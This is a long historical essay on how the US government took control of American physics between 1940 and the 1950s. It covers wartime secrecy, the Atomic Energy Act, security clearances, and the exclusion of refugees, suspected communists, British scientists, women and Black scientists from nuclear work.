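# Who was excluded from American physics when the state took it over, and what that suggests for national AI projects

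## How did American physics come under state control?

Between 1940 and the mid-1950s the United States government became the main funder of American physics and a major employer of physicists. Universities and private firms still ran most of the laboratories, but federal agencies set much of the direction of research and decided which findings stayed secret. This can fairly be called nationalisation, if the word means control rather than full ownership. The shift began with the wartime radar and atomic bomb projects, and Congress made much of it permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Officials could now decide which physicists worked on large parts of their own subject, a power nobody in Washington had held in 1939.

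### A small, poor and mostly open field

University science before 1940 existed in "respectably independent poverty", according to Lee DuBridge (1955), a physicist who by then headed the California Institute of Technology. Writing in *The American Scientist*, he remembered a profession in which nobody called scientific work "secret" and people took loyalty for granted, much as they did honesty.

Before the state took control, almost none of the funding for American physics was federal. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Kaiser's Interview* (2014), Kaiser, a historian of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says the money came from student fees, contracts with local companies, individual donors, and foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie. The heads of the elite universities wanted to keep the federal government out, and it had little wish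 to get involved. In the 1920s, MIT tied itself so closely to industry that sponsors' trade secrecy sometimes kept results out of the journals, and some of the faculty objected. Still, a physicist who fell out with one funder could look for another.

Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, credits a decade of Rockefeller-funded fellowships with bringing American physics level with Europe's by the 1930s. Refugees from fascism then improved it further. Some of them were the first people in America to argue that some physics research should be kept secret.

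### The physicists censor themselves, 1939–40

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs what physicists did with that knowledge from letters and interviews.

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep fission research out of print. Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Italy and was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" By mid-March 1939 the Columbia group had measured roughly two neutrons per fission, enough to make a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold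 the papers. Szilard and three other émigrés, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf, then tried to build an international pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

Leading British physicists agreed to the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and needed credit for being first to win money for nuclear power research. A mistaken press release had also convinced the French that the Americans were already leaking. As far as the team knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Weart suggests they might have found it more plausible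 if Fermi or a well-known American had written. The French published their own neutron count on 22 April 1939, and within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany were alerting their governments.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked. Szilard had hoped that a small federal committee on uranium, under Lyman Briggs, would impose secrecy, but in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer only suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged this in June. He used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission. His group let the harmless ones through and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Physicists who would have resisted six months earlier now complied, because France was falling. Within weeks the censorship was complete, and the government had taken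 no part in it.

The secrecy probably mattered. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them inside a reactor, but they did not publish their measurement. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and spent the war short of the rare alternative, deuterium. Weart claims only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and nobody can test that. Still, the case is evidence against the view that scientific secrecy never achieves anything.

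Breit's system sorted papers and countries. It involved no checks on a physicist's politics or birthplace, and could hardly have done so when its keenest advocates were recent immigrants. But it did create insiders, because a physicist left off Breit's mailing list could no longer follow the field.

### Contracts, then the Army

Federal money arrived at about the same time. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and former vice-president of MIT. Bush chose to pay universities through contracts rather than gifts or grants, and the use of contracts continued after the war. As Kaiser explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, the contract kept the form of a bargain between two independent parties, even though no university was close to being the government's equal.

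The first major result was the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which began developing radar in the autumn of 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor. It started with little more than a phone call and some requisitioned parking spaces, according to Kaiser, and grew to a technical staff of about 4,000. Uranium research also grew through contracts with universities such as Columbia, Chicago and California.

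In the summer of 1942 the Army took over the bomb work, and in September it put General Leslie Groves in charge. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* describes the project as a secret, nationwide enterprise that carried science from the laboratory into combat. The physicists now worked under Army rules, so secrecy no longer depended on their consent, and Army security officers decided who could enter.

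Nuclear research was already restricted when the Army took over, mostly by self-censorship and the early contracts. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) quotes Gaylord Harnwell, chairman of physics at the University of Pennsylvania, who wrote in 1946 that unrestricted nuclear research "ceased abruptly in 1941". By his account, it ended a year before Groves took charge.

### The fight over the peacetime law

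After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the bomb project. The War Department proposed the May-Johnson bill, and on 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves, Bush and the Harvard president James Conant all testified that only government control, with sweeping powers, could prevent misuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, found the bill acceptable with some misgivings, as did Fermi and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley. Many lower-ranking scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites objected. According to the government's history site for Oak Ridge, Y-12, they complained that the bill kept nuclear research under military control and hindered a return to the free exchange of scientific information.

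The opponents won at first, when Truman dropped the bill. On 20 December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that would create a civilian commission. The physicist Edward Condon helped draft it. Groves opposed it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small.

The scientists did much worse on secrecy, but a small episode from the spring of 1946 shows how free they still were to publish before the law passed. *Physical Review* was holding 18 papers and letters that their authors had voluntarily withheld, including the two reports from early 1941 that announced the element later named plutonium. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces the letters in which the journal's editor, John Tate, asked whether to print them. Condon, then president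 of the American Physical Society, thought further delay harmful but advised checking first because of the "spy scare hysteria." Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, replied on 4 April that such a paper was the author's property. He wrote that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent man would do so because of the Espionage Act. Tate printed many of the papers in the April issue.

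Four months later Tolman's advice would have been wrong.

### What the Atomic Energy Act did

Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army in January 1947. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. Civilians controlled the Commission, but the military kept some influence. The head of the weapons division had to come from the armed forces, though a retired officer could hold the post, and a committee of the armed services could appeal against the Commission's decisions to the president through the service secretaries.

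The government began by taking ownership of nuclear materials and plants. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the Commission's property. It banned private ownership and provided compensation for anyone who had held some. The Commission also became the sole owner of every plant able to produce the material in bomb quantities. Researchers could borrow material, and Congress told the Commission to distribute enough for widespread independent work, but not to anyone whose possession of it the Commission judged "inimical to the common defense and security".

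The Act also controlled information. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except data the Commission had decided could safely be published. An official normally makes a document secret by stamping it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a professor worked it out alone with no government money, and it stayed secret until the Commission released it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Act did instruct the Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas on which scientific progress depends, and it barred research contracts from restricting publication further than the law did, but it left the Commission to decide what to release. A decade later,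 Phelps and Pollard wrote in *Physics Physicists and Security* (1956) that large areas of basic research, especially in nuclear physics, had been secret.

The Act did most to decide who could be a nuclear physicist through a condition on contracts. AEC contractors had to agree in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated and reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had concluded that access would not endanger the country. People to whom the Army had already given access could keep it while the checks were completed. Congress went further for the Commission's own employees, requiring the FBI report before hiring whether or not the job involved secrets. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code still uses the phrase "character, associations, and loyalty", with the Office of Personnel Management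 in the FBI's place.

That condition explains how a university could run a laboratory day to day while the state controlled it. The University of California ran Los Alamos, hired its scientists and paid their salaries. But the Act had transferred the Manhattan Project's facilities, equipment and contracts to the Commission. A contractor producing fissionable material had to accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's security rules and ask permission to subcontract. The university had also promised in writing to keep out people without clearance, so it enforced the exclusions itself. Its physics department could still choose the best candidate for a secret project, but the federal government could block the choice.

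### The money and the numbers

Universities took part willingly. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, found that physicists and administrators were planning the post-war boom as early as 1943. At Harvard in December 1944, Edwin Kemble was drafting a programme that included new theorists, a wind tunnel and a science centre costing up to two million dollars. He justified it to Conant partly on the grounds of "future national safety".

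Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in 15 years, starting on the eve of the war, according to the standard figures, which come from the historian Paul Forman and appear in an MIT lecture by Kaiser (2020). Defence-related federal agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. Both percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a defence agency, so they do not show that the armed services alone paid for nearly everything. Kaiser calls the AEC nominally civilian, but counting it is defensible because it built the country's nuclear weapons. It also makes sense for the question of who could work, because the AEC's founding law required an FBI check.

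The number of physicists grew along with the funding. Kaiser (2012) calculates in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that the yearly output of physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, compared with every 18 years at the pace of the 1930s. Part of this growth was recovery, because the war had emptied the graduate schools and output in 1945 was very low. But every other field was recovering too, and physics grew faster than all of them, nearly twice as fast as chemistry.

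Officials saw these graduates as a strategic resource. Henry Smyth, a physicist and AEC commissioner, described scientific manpower around 1950 as a "war commodity" to stockpile and ration, according to slides for the same lecture (Kaiser 2020, *Cold War Classroom*). In a July 1951 memo, the AEC calculated how many particle accelerators to build by dividing the number of willing nuclear physicists by five, the size of an effective team. The accelerators were partly a way to keep physicists on hand. Of those who finished doctorates with AEC support in 1953, 75% took jobs with the AEC.

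None of these figures gives the share of physicists who needed a security clearance, and the funding percentages are a poor substitute because much of the research they cover was open. Livingston's *Employment Problems of Young Physicists* (1955) reports a survey of 61 graduate students at three large universities in the summer of 1954, in which 46% had reservations about jobs requiring clearance and 45% would accept somewhat lower pay to avoid one. The sample is small, and the students answered during heavy newspaper coverage of the Oppenheimer case, but the results suggest that clearance had become a normal consideration for people choosing a job as they entered the field.

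### Clearance, loyalty and risk

A security clearance is an official decision that a particular person may see secret information. Investigators collect information about the person, and an official or a board then uses it to predict whether the person will let secrets out, for any reason. Someone entirely loyal can fail because of drink, debts, carelessness or a relative whom a foreign government could threaten. A person who fails is called a "security risk".

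A loyalty test is instead about whether a person is faithful to the government, and it need not involve secrets. Wang distinguishes the two by who had to pass them. Scientists on classified projects needed security clearance, while under the federal loyalty programme, which Truman began in 1947, every government employee had to pass a loyalty check or lose the job, even a botanist in the Department of Agriculture who never saw a classified page.

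Disloyalty and security risk are distinct in principle, but the 1946 Act had already blurred them by making loyalty one of three subjects of a security investigation. The public blurred them further, so a physicist refused clearance over a drinking problem could leave with a reputation for treason. DuBridge complained that "security risk" now implied disloyalty, or at least inexcusable carelessness, even though every human being is some risk. He wrote that an employer may fire a man for petty theft but should not call in the security board to do it.

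In 1935 a refusal by one sponsor would have been a minor setback. By 1950 most of the other possible sponsors were branches of the same government, and a rival university probably depended on the same contracts. Nuclear physicists were the most constrained, because the Commission owned the plutonium and enriched uranium and paid for almost all the big accelerators. Even a rich private backer could not simply buy them what they needed. No law stopped an uncleared physicist from teaching or doing theory, but experimentalists needed machines and materials, and without clearance they could not read the restricted results their colleagues were using.

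## Who was let into the wartime bomb project, and who was kept out?

The bomb project's Army security officers distrusted foreign-born physicists and anyone close to the Communist Party. They still let many of them in, because General Groves cared more about finishing the bomb quickly than about removing every risk. The project could spare most of the people they kept out or removed.

### Two enemy aliens in Birmingham

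Britain faced this question before the United States did. In early 1940 Otto Frisch, an Austrian, and Rudolf Peierls, born in Germany, were refugees at the University of Birmingham. The physics department there was busy with radar, but the two men couldn't work on it because they counted as enemy aliens, meaning citizens of a country at war with Britain. They could still work on uranium because few British officials thought it had any military use.

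In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote a six-page memorandum on how to make a bomb. Physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough, if someone could separate it out. Their figure was far too low, but the right answer was still only tens of kilograms, which a large industrial effort could produce.

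The authors had little access to politicians, so they gave the memorandum to the head of their department, Mark Oliphant. It went from Oliphant to Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on air defence, and then to a new committee code-named MAUD, which concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible (Lee, 2022, *Crucial?*). By then officials had classified the memorandum as top secret. According to the University of Birmingham, they did not let the two "enemy aliens" who had written it see it again.

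Britain needed both men too much to exclude them for long. By the end of 1943 Peierls was working in the United States. Frisch later led the group at Los Alamos that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, which he and Peierls had estimated in Birmingham.

### Fermi, Einstein and Szilard

American officials were just as wary of refugees. In a report of 13 August 1940, Army Intelligence described Fermi as a Fascist and Szilard as pro-German, and advised against giving either of them secret work (reproduced in Byers, 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*).

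Both descriptions were wrong. Fermi had fled Italy because its anti-Jewish laws applied to his wife, as Time recounts. Szilard, who was Jewish, had left Berlin in 1933 after Hitler took power, and he had led the campaign to keep fission research out of German hands. Byers, a physicist who studied under Fermi, thinks the report shows how badly the investigators did their job. She adds that it reflects nothing Einstein and Wigner told the FBI about the two men. This second criticism looks unfair, because Spartacus Educational's *Leo Szilard* dates Einstein's interview to 1 November, more than two months after the report.

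The Army's doubts delayed Fermi but did not stop him. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's research effort, did not question Fermi's loyalty, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb 1943* (2012). But Bush was unsure what the Army would decide, and in the meantime, he wrote, "we are not giving him information." The Army cleared Fermi only after "a good deal of protest," and only for a subordinate role in a small part of the work at Columbia. In the summer of 1941 Bush still doubted that the Army would change its mind about an Italian citizen. Yet nobody in America knew more about neutrons, and in December 1942 Fermi directed the first sustained chain reaction, in Chicago. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944.

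Army Intelligence refused Einstein a clearance in July 1940, according to the American Museum of Natural History, and the project's scientists were forbidden to consult him. In August 1939 he had signed the letter, which Szilard helped him draft, warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb. The recommendation against him cited his "radical background". Much of the evidence was weak. The History Reader's *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb* reports the writer Fred Jerome's finding that 80 percent of the dossier came from a single pamphlet, which a group called the Woman Patriot Corporation had produced in 1932 to try to keep Einstein out of the country.

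Einstein became an American citizen later in 1940 but never joined the project, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Pioneers Albert Einstein*. Nobody had a pressing reason to push for his inclusion because, although he was the most famous physicist in the world, he was not a nuclear physicist, and others could do the project's calculations.

Szilard was a harder case because he was already inside the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's centre for plutonium research at the University of Chicago, and had designed the Chicago reactor with Fermi. He argued openly that scientists should lead the project and that the Army's limits on discussion were harmful. Groves disliked him at once. In October 1942, weeks after taking command, Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposed interning him for the rest of the war. The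 label was legally correct, because Hungary was then at war with the United States. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves held the letter back only because Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent a hasty telegram.

Groves had Szilard watched instead. The agents found nothing, and in June 1943 security officials recommended that they stop. Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". He reasoned that a letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information, so the Army could not disregard Szilard until it was certain he was "100% reliable".

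No amount of surveillance could have met that standard, and the same argument would have justified following every scientist on the project. Groves had particular reasons for applying it to Szilard. In a June 1945 memo quoted in The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *The Plot Against Leo Szilard* (2015), he gave Szilard's "background" as one reason for the investigation. He also claimed that Szilard "really had little to do with" starting the project, which is hard to reconcile with the letter to Roosevelt. Szilard seems to have found the surveillance funny. Byers recalls that Szilard liked to tell how he shook off the agents following him, then greeted them and invited them for hot coffee.

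Szilard never received clearance for Los Alamos, but he kept his place in Chicago until the end of the war. He had less protection once the bomb was finished. When he applied to work on peaceful uses of atomic energy at the new Argonne National Laboratory, it turned him down, largely because of Groves's continuing influence. He then moved into biology.

### How the Army sorted people

Before the Army arrived, the project's strict security rules were loosely followed. The government's research committee had required clearances and limits on discussion since 1940. In February 1942 James Conant, who chaired the committee, asked John Lansdale, a lawyer serving in Army intelligence, to find out how well scientists at Berkeley were keeping secrets. In his draft memoir, *Military Service* (1987), Lansdale recalls posing as a civilian at the faculty club. He walked through two open gates to a new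 cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and the construction superintendent told him that the uranium work was aimed at a "new explosive". Lansdale decided that he could easily have stolen the blueprints. In about two weeks he met only one man who was reluctant to talk. He later returned in uniform and read extracts from his diary aloud to the scientists.

Groves put Lansdale in charge of security in September 1942. Lansdale soon had several hundred officers and agents, who reported through him to Groves rather than to their nominal commanders. They investigated people who needed access to secrets and checked every name against the FBI's files. Scientists who had recently come from abroad, especially from places under Axis control, typically got a second, more thorough investigation, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

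Lansdale treated members of the Communist Party, and people clearly in sympathy with it, as security risks. He regarded the American party as loyal to Moscow and, in effect, a branch of Soviet intelligence. He thought very liberal opinions, or membership in an organisation with communist ties, were only reasons to investigate further. He struggled to make other officers respect that distinction. When he reviewed Army investigations earlier in the war, he was appalled to see investigators conclude from rumour that someone was disloyal. He also accused the FBI of sending out unedited files that mixed solid information with hearsay.

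A clearance gave a person access to only part of the project. Under compartmentalisation, supervisors told each worker only what the job required, and badge colours showed who could know what. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while leading scientists wore white ones, which at Los Alamos let them attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress.

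Oppenheimer wanted his scientists to talk freely to one another, and Los Alamos began holding a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it revealed too much. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, even though Los Alamos needed that information. Edward Condon, the laboratory's first associate director, resigned within weeks, partly over such restrictions.

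Officers also read the scientists' mail, listened to some of their long-distance calls and limited their travel. Even so, night patrols at Los Alamos picked up about thirty secret documents a week that someone had forgotten to lock away.

### Oppenheimer's waiver

Groves appointed Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos in February 1943, knowing that Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. By Lansdale's usual standards, Oppenheimer should not have received a full one. He had given money to communist-supported causes and sent Spanish war relief through the Communist Party until the spring of 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center says that his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been communists, but that Oppenheimer himself never joined the party.

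Some of the other evidence was much weaker. In a memo to Groves on 6 July 1943, Lansdale listed "Communist front" organisations with which Oppenheimer had been associated, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumers Union, which tests household products. Those associations alone would have fallen well short of the standard Lansdale describes in his memoir.

Army officers disagreed about how dangerous Oppenheimer was. One intelligence officer at Los Alamos accused him of "playing a key part" in Soviet espionage attempts, according to National Geographic's *Oppenheimer*. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who led Army counterintelligence on the West Coast, reported on 29 June 1943 that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party".

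Writing more than forty years later, Lansdale remembered Pash recommending very strongly against clearance. Pash's 1943 report was milder, as the National Counterintelligence Center describes it. Pash listed replacing Oppenheimer and training a possible successor as options, but he recommended bringing Oppenheimer to Washington, warning him about the Espionage Act and keeping him in the job. He expected Oppenheimer to cooperate to protect his reputation and his future. He also suggested giving him two bodyguards, who would supposedly protect him from Axis agents but would also watch him. The report is better evidence than Lansdale's memoir, so Groves probably overruled his officers less dramatically than the familiar story suggests. Lansdale came to favour clearance after long conversations with Oppenheimer and his wife.

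Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance verbally on 15 July and in writing on 20 July. He wanted it issued "without delay", regardless of what information his officers had, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

Both men responsible for the decision later admitted that Oppenheimer was cleared because the project needed him. Groves told the Secretary of War in 1947 that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared him. Lansdale wrote that he would not have recommended clearance for someone with the same record who was unimportant to the work. He described an aggressive search for another director, which found nobody suitable. Need could not excuse everything, though. When Lansdale asked what Groves would do if they became convinced that Oppenheimer was a spy, Groves replied that he would "blow the project wide open".

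### The Berkeley students

Oppenheimer's students received no waivers. The most serious evidence concerned Joseph Weinberg, a young physicist working on the project at Berkeley. In March 1943 a hidden microphone picked up Weinberg talking to Steve Nelson, a Communist Party official, in Nelson's house. Nelson said he wanted an "absolutely trustworthy" comrade. Weinberg agreed to supply information for the Soviet Union and described the project as he understood it. Lansdale credits the recording to Pash's Army unit, although historians usually credit the FBI.

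The same conversation counted in Oppenheimer's favour. Nelson and Weinberg agreed that he had changed and was drifting away from his communist friends, and Nelson complained that Oppenheimer's wife was influencing him "in the wrong direction". Oppenheimer warned Lansdale that Weinberg was "quite a red". Lansdale remembered Oppenheimer as one of the very few senior scientists on the project who never protested when Lansdale refused clearance to suspected communists.

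Agents identified some of Nelson's contacts by luck. They were following a group of men who had left his house when a street photographer took the men's picture and tried to sell it to them. The men refused, so the agents bought it. According to Lansdale, everyone in the picture was a communist and worked on the project, and at least three of them were soon in the Army.

Lansdale thought the recordings proved crimes, but a trial would have revealed too many secrets. He used the draft instead. Most young men on the project were exempt from military service because of their work, so the Army could remove someone by ending his exemption and posting him somewhere isolated. It did not have to hold a hearing or explain itself. The Army already handled suspect soldiers in a similar way. At Lansdale's suggestion, it had formed special units, with one company for communist sympathisers and another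 for Nazi sympathisers. It eventually sent the first to fight the Germans and the second to fight the Japanese, and Lansdale heard that both served with distinction.

Quiet removal also worked against a real spy. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, was working for Soviet military intelligence until the Army "abruptly but quietly removed" him, in the words of The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

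Lansdale names only one of the Berkeley suspects, Weinberg. Two more of Oppenheimer's students came under suspicion. Rossi Lomanitz was active in a union that was trying to organise the Radiation Laboratory, and Lansdale associated that union with communists. Lomanitz lost his exemption in 1943 and went into the Army. Oppenheimer asked for David Bohm to join him at Los Alamos, but the Army refused, and Bohm stayed in Berkeley. The case against both men rested mainly on their communist ties.

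Groves was more lenient with Oppenheimer than with unknown physicists, but not simply because Oppenheimer was famous. Weinberg had offered to pass on secrets, and there was no record of Oppenheimer doing anything similar. Bohm is a fairer comparison, because he and Oppenheimer both had communist associations. Groves could find only one man he wanted as director, but he had other young theorists to choose from. The project's leaders had also made it official policy early on to weigh the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute, and Groves wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

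### Britain is let in, then shut out

American officials made a similar calculation about Britain. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in theory, and in October Roosevelt suggested that the two countries might run their efforts jointly. Churchill waited two months and then sent a cool reply. By the time he proposed an equal partnership in June 1942, the Americans had overtaken the British and were no longer interested. In early 1943 a memorandum restricted the exchange of information with Britain and Canada to areas where their help would benefit the American project.

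The British got back into the project for political reasons. Groves might have managed without their physicists, but the decision was no longer his. In August 1943, at a conference in Quebec, Roosevelt agreed to renew cooperation. In return, according to Lee, Churchill accepted an American commander for the Normandy landings. Churchill also gave up any claim to commercial uses of atomic energy beyond what the president considered fair.

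Nineteen scientists from the British mission eventually worked at Los Alamos, and about 35 joined the team at Berkeley, according to *The British Mission*, a short history by Fakley, a British defence official. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its own people, so refugees could enter through London without the investigation the Army gave foreign scientists it recruited itself. Frisch and Peierls came in this way, and so did Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who was spying for the Soviet Union.

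Six members of the British mission led joint groups at Los Alamos, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that made it possible to compress a bomb's core evenly. But the Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Groves later acknowledged that the mission had contributed substantially, but insisted that the United States could have managed without it.

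After the war, Congress acted as if the United States did not need Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred officials from giving other nations restricted data or information about technical processes, and it made no exception for wartime partners. Some of the British scientists were still at Los Alamos when it passed. They lost access to documents and reports they had been free to use, although nobody had found anything new against them. According to Lee, some historians have recently argued that the Act was less of a break than it seemed, because American officials had already wanted to keep the project to themselves during the war. The restrictions of early 1943 support that view.

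The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. Congress relaxed the law in 1954, and the two governments signed a limited agreement the following year. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958. Fakley writes that when the two sides then compared their work, they found they had developed remarkably similar technology. The ban had forced Britain to repeat a great deal of work but had not stopped it from becoming a nuclear power.

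### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in 1944 and left voluntarily within a year. He later said he had joined only because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned the attempt, he asked to go home.

American security officers responded with a file that accused Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, showed him the accusations, and Rotblat rebutted most of them. Officials let him leave on condition that he did not tell his colleagues the real reason, so he said he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. More than a decade later, according to the Department of Energy, he and Szilard were founding members of the Pugwash Conference, where scientists worked for the control of nuclear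 arms.

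## How did race, sex, religion and sexuality limit who could take part?

Before security screening played any part, universities and employers had turned away most of the women and Black Americans who might have become physicists. The government inherited these exclusions and relaxed them during the war because it was short of scientists. It also added its own barriers. It built a segregated town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in the 1950s its written rules counted homosexuality against federal employees. It is less clear whether antisemitism drove the 1953 suspensions at an Army laboratory in New Jersey.

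### Who had the training

Only 30 African Americans earned doctorates in any branch of chemistry between 1916 and the start of 1940, according to the Science History Institute's *Chemical Relations*. Two of them were brothers, William and Lawrence Knox. When William entered Harvard in 1921, the university kept students of color out of the freshman dormitories. Bates College admitted Lawrence under a 3% quota for minorities, including Jews. William earned his doctorate at MIT and Lawrence his at Harvard, where his supervisor praised his experiments as the neatest of any research student's. Neither could find a research job, so both went back to teaching at Black colleges in the South, which could afford little more than basic glassware.

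Women with doctorates faced different obstacles. Many universities had anti-nepotism rules against employing both a husband and wife, and in practice the wife usually went without a post. Maria Goeppert Mayer, a German-born theorist, spent the 1930s at Johns Hopkins University without a regular faculty job because her husband was a professor there. During the war she worked on separating uranium isotopes at Columbia. Afterwards the University of Chicago made them both professors but paid only her husband. She shared the 1963 Nobel Prize in Physics.

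The federal government staffed the bomb project with people the universities had trained and employed, so the universities' exclusionary rules carried over into the project, even though the government had written none of them.

### Black scientists at Chicago and Columbia

The war made some employers less restrictive about whom they hired. In June 1941 President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8802, which banned racial discrimination in defence employment. The National Park Service's *African Americans at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge* (2019) identifies 19 Black scientists and technicians on the bomb project, 13 of them at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory and three at Columbia. The list is probably incomplete, because it leaves out James Forde, whom Columbia hired at 17 to clean tubes in an acid bath. It may also be slightly too broad, because it includes Lawrence Knox, whose war work at Columbia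 was on the malaria drug quinine.

Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, supported hiring without regard to race, though the National Park Service found no evidence that he sought out Black scientists. At Columbia, William Knox joined a group studying the corrosive uranium gas used to separate isotopes. When the leader of the corrosion section left, the chemist Willard Libby put Knox in charge of its all-white staff.

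The American Institute of Physics has collected biographies of many of these scientists, beginning with Collins's *Benjamin Franklin Scott* (2022). They show what work the scientists found after the war:

| Scientist | Wartime post | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| J. Ernest Wilkins Jr. | Chicago, mathematical physics | American Optical Company, then the nuclear industry |
| Edwin Russell | Chicago, separating plutonium from uranium | Allen University, then DuPont's Savannah River nuclear laboratory from 1953 |
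| Moddie Taylor | Chicago, chemistry of rare-earth metals | Lincoln University in Missouri, then Howard University |
| Jasper Jeffries | Chicago, physicist | Head of physics at North Carolina A&T, later an engineer in industry |
| Harold Delaney | Chicago, chemist | North Carolina A&T, then Morgan State |
| Benjamin Scott | Chicago, chemist | Making Geiger counters, then chief chemist at an instrument company |
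| Harold Evans | Chicago, associate chemist | Argonne National Laboratory, until he retired |
| Lloyd Quarterman | Chicago, junior chemist | Argonne National Laboratory |
| George Reed | Chicago, uranium chemistry | Chicago doctorate, then Argonne from 1952 |
| Ralph Gardner-Chavis | Chicago, plutonium research | Waiter from 1947 to 1949, then chemist at Standard Oil |
| William Knox | Columbia, head of the corrosion section | Eastman Kodak |
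| George Carter | Columbia, fission research | Little known |

Four of the twelve (Russell, Taylor, Jeffries and Delaney) took jobs at Black colleges, the main employers of Black scientists before the war. Others did better than they could have expected in 1940. Argonne, the government laboratory that grew out of the Chicago project, employed three of them for decades. Knox got his job at Kodak on Libby's recommendation and earned 21 patents there. Gardner-Chavis could not find professional work, despite four years of secret plutonium research. Having only a bachelor's degree may also have counted against him, but Argonne kept Quarterman on when he had no higher degree.

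Reed believed his life would have gone very differently without the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *African-American Scientists in the Manhattan Project* quotes him as crediting the wartime need for manpower. General Groves had overlooked Oppenheimer's politics because of the same need.

### Wilkins and the move to Oak Ridge

Wilkins entered the University of Chicago at 13 and earned his doctorate in mathematics at 19. No major research institution offered him a job, so he taught at the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, until the Metallurgical Laboratory recruited him in 1944. He joined Eugene Wigner's group, which worked on reactor theory and design. When the group moved to Oak Ridge that autumn, Wilkins stayed behind.

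On 18 September 1944 Edward Teller, by then at Los Alamos, wrote about Wilkins to Harold Urey, who directed war research at Columbia. Teller passed on Wigner's opinion that Wilkins was doing excellent work. He explained that Wilkins was "a colored man" and that, since the group was going to Oak Ridge, "it is not possible for him to continue work with that group". He suggested recruiting Wilkins for "our work" instead. The National Park Service found no sign that Urey followed this up, and Wilkins stayed in Chicago until 1946.

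Teller evidently thought Urey needed no further explanation. But historians do not know whether the Army ever formally barred Wilkins from Oak Ridge. A friend, Ronald Mickens, said in 2018 that Wilkins would never have gone there under the conditions Black people had to live in. Either way, Wigner's group lost one of its mathematicians because of segregation, though nobody had questioned his loyalty.

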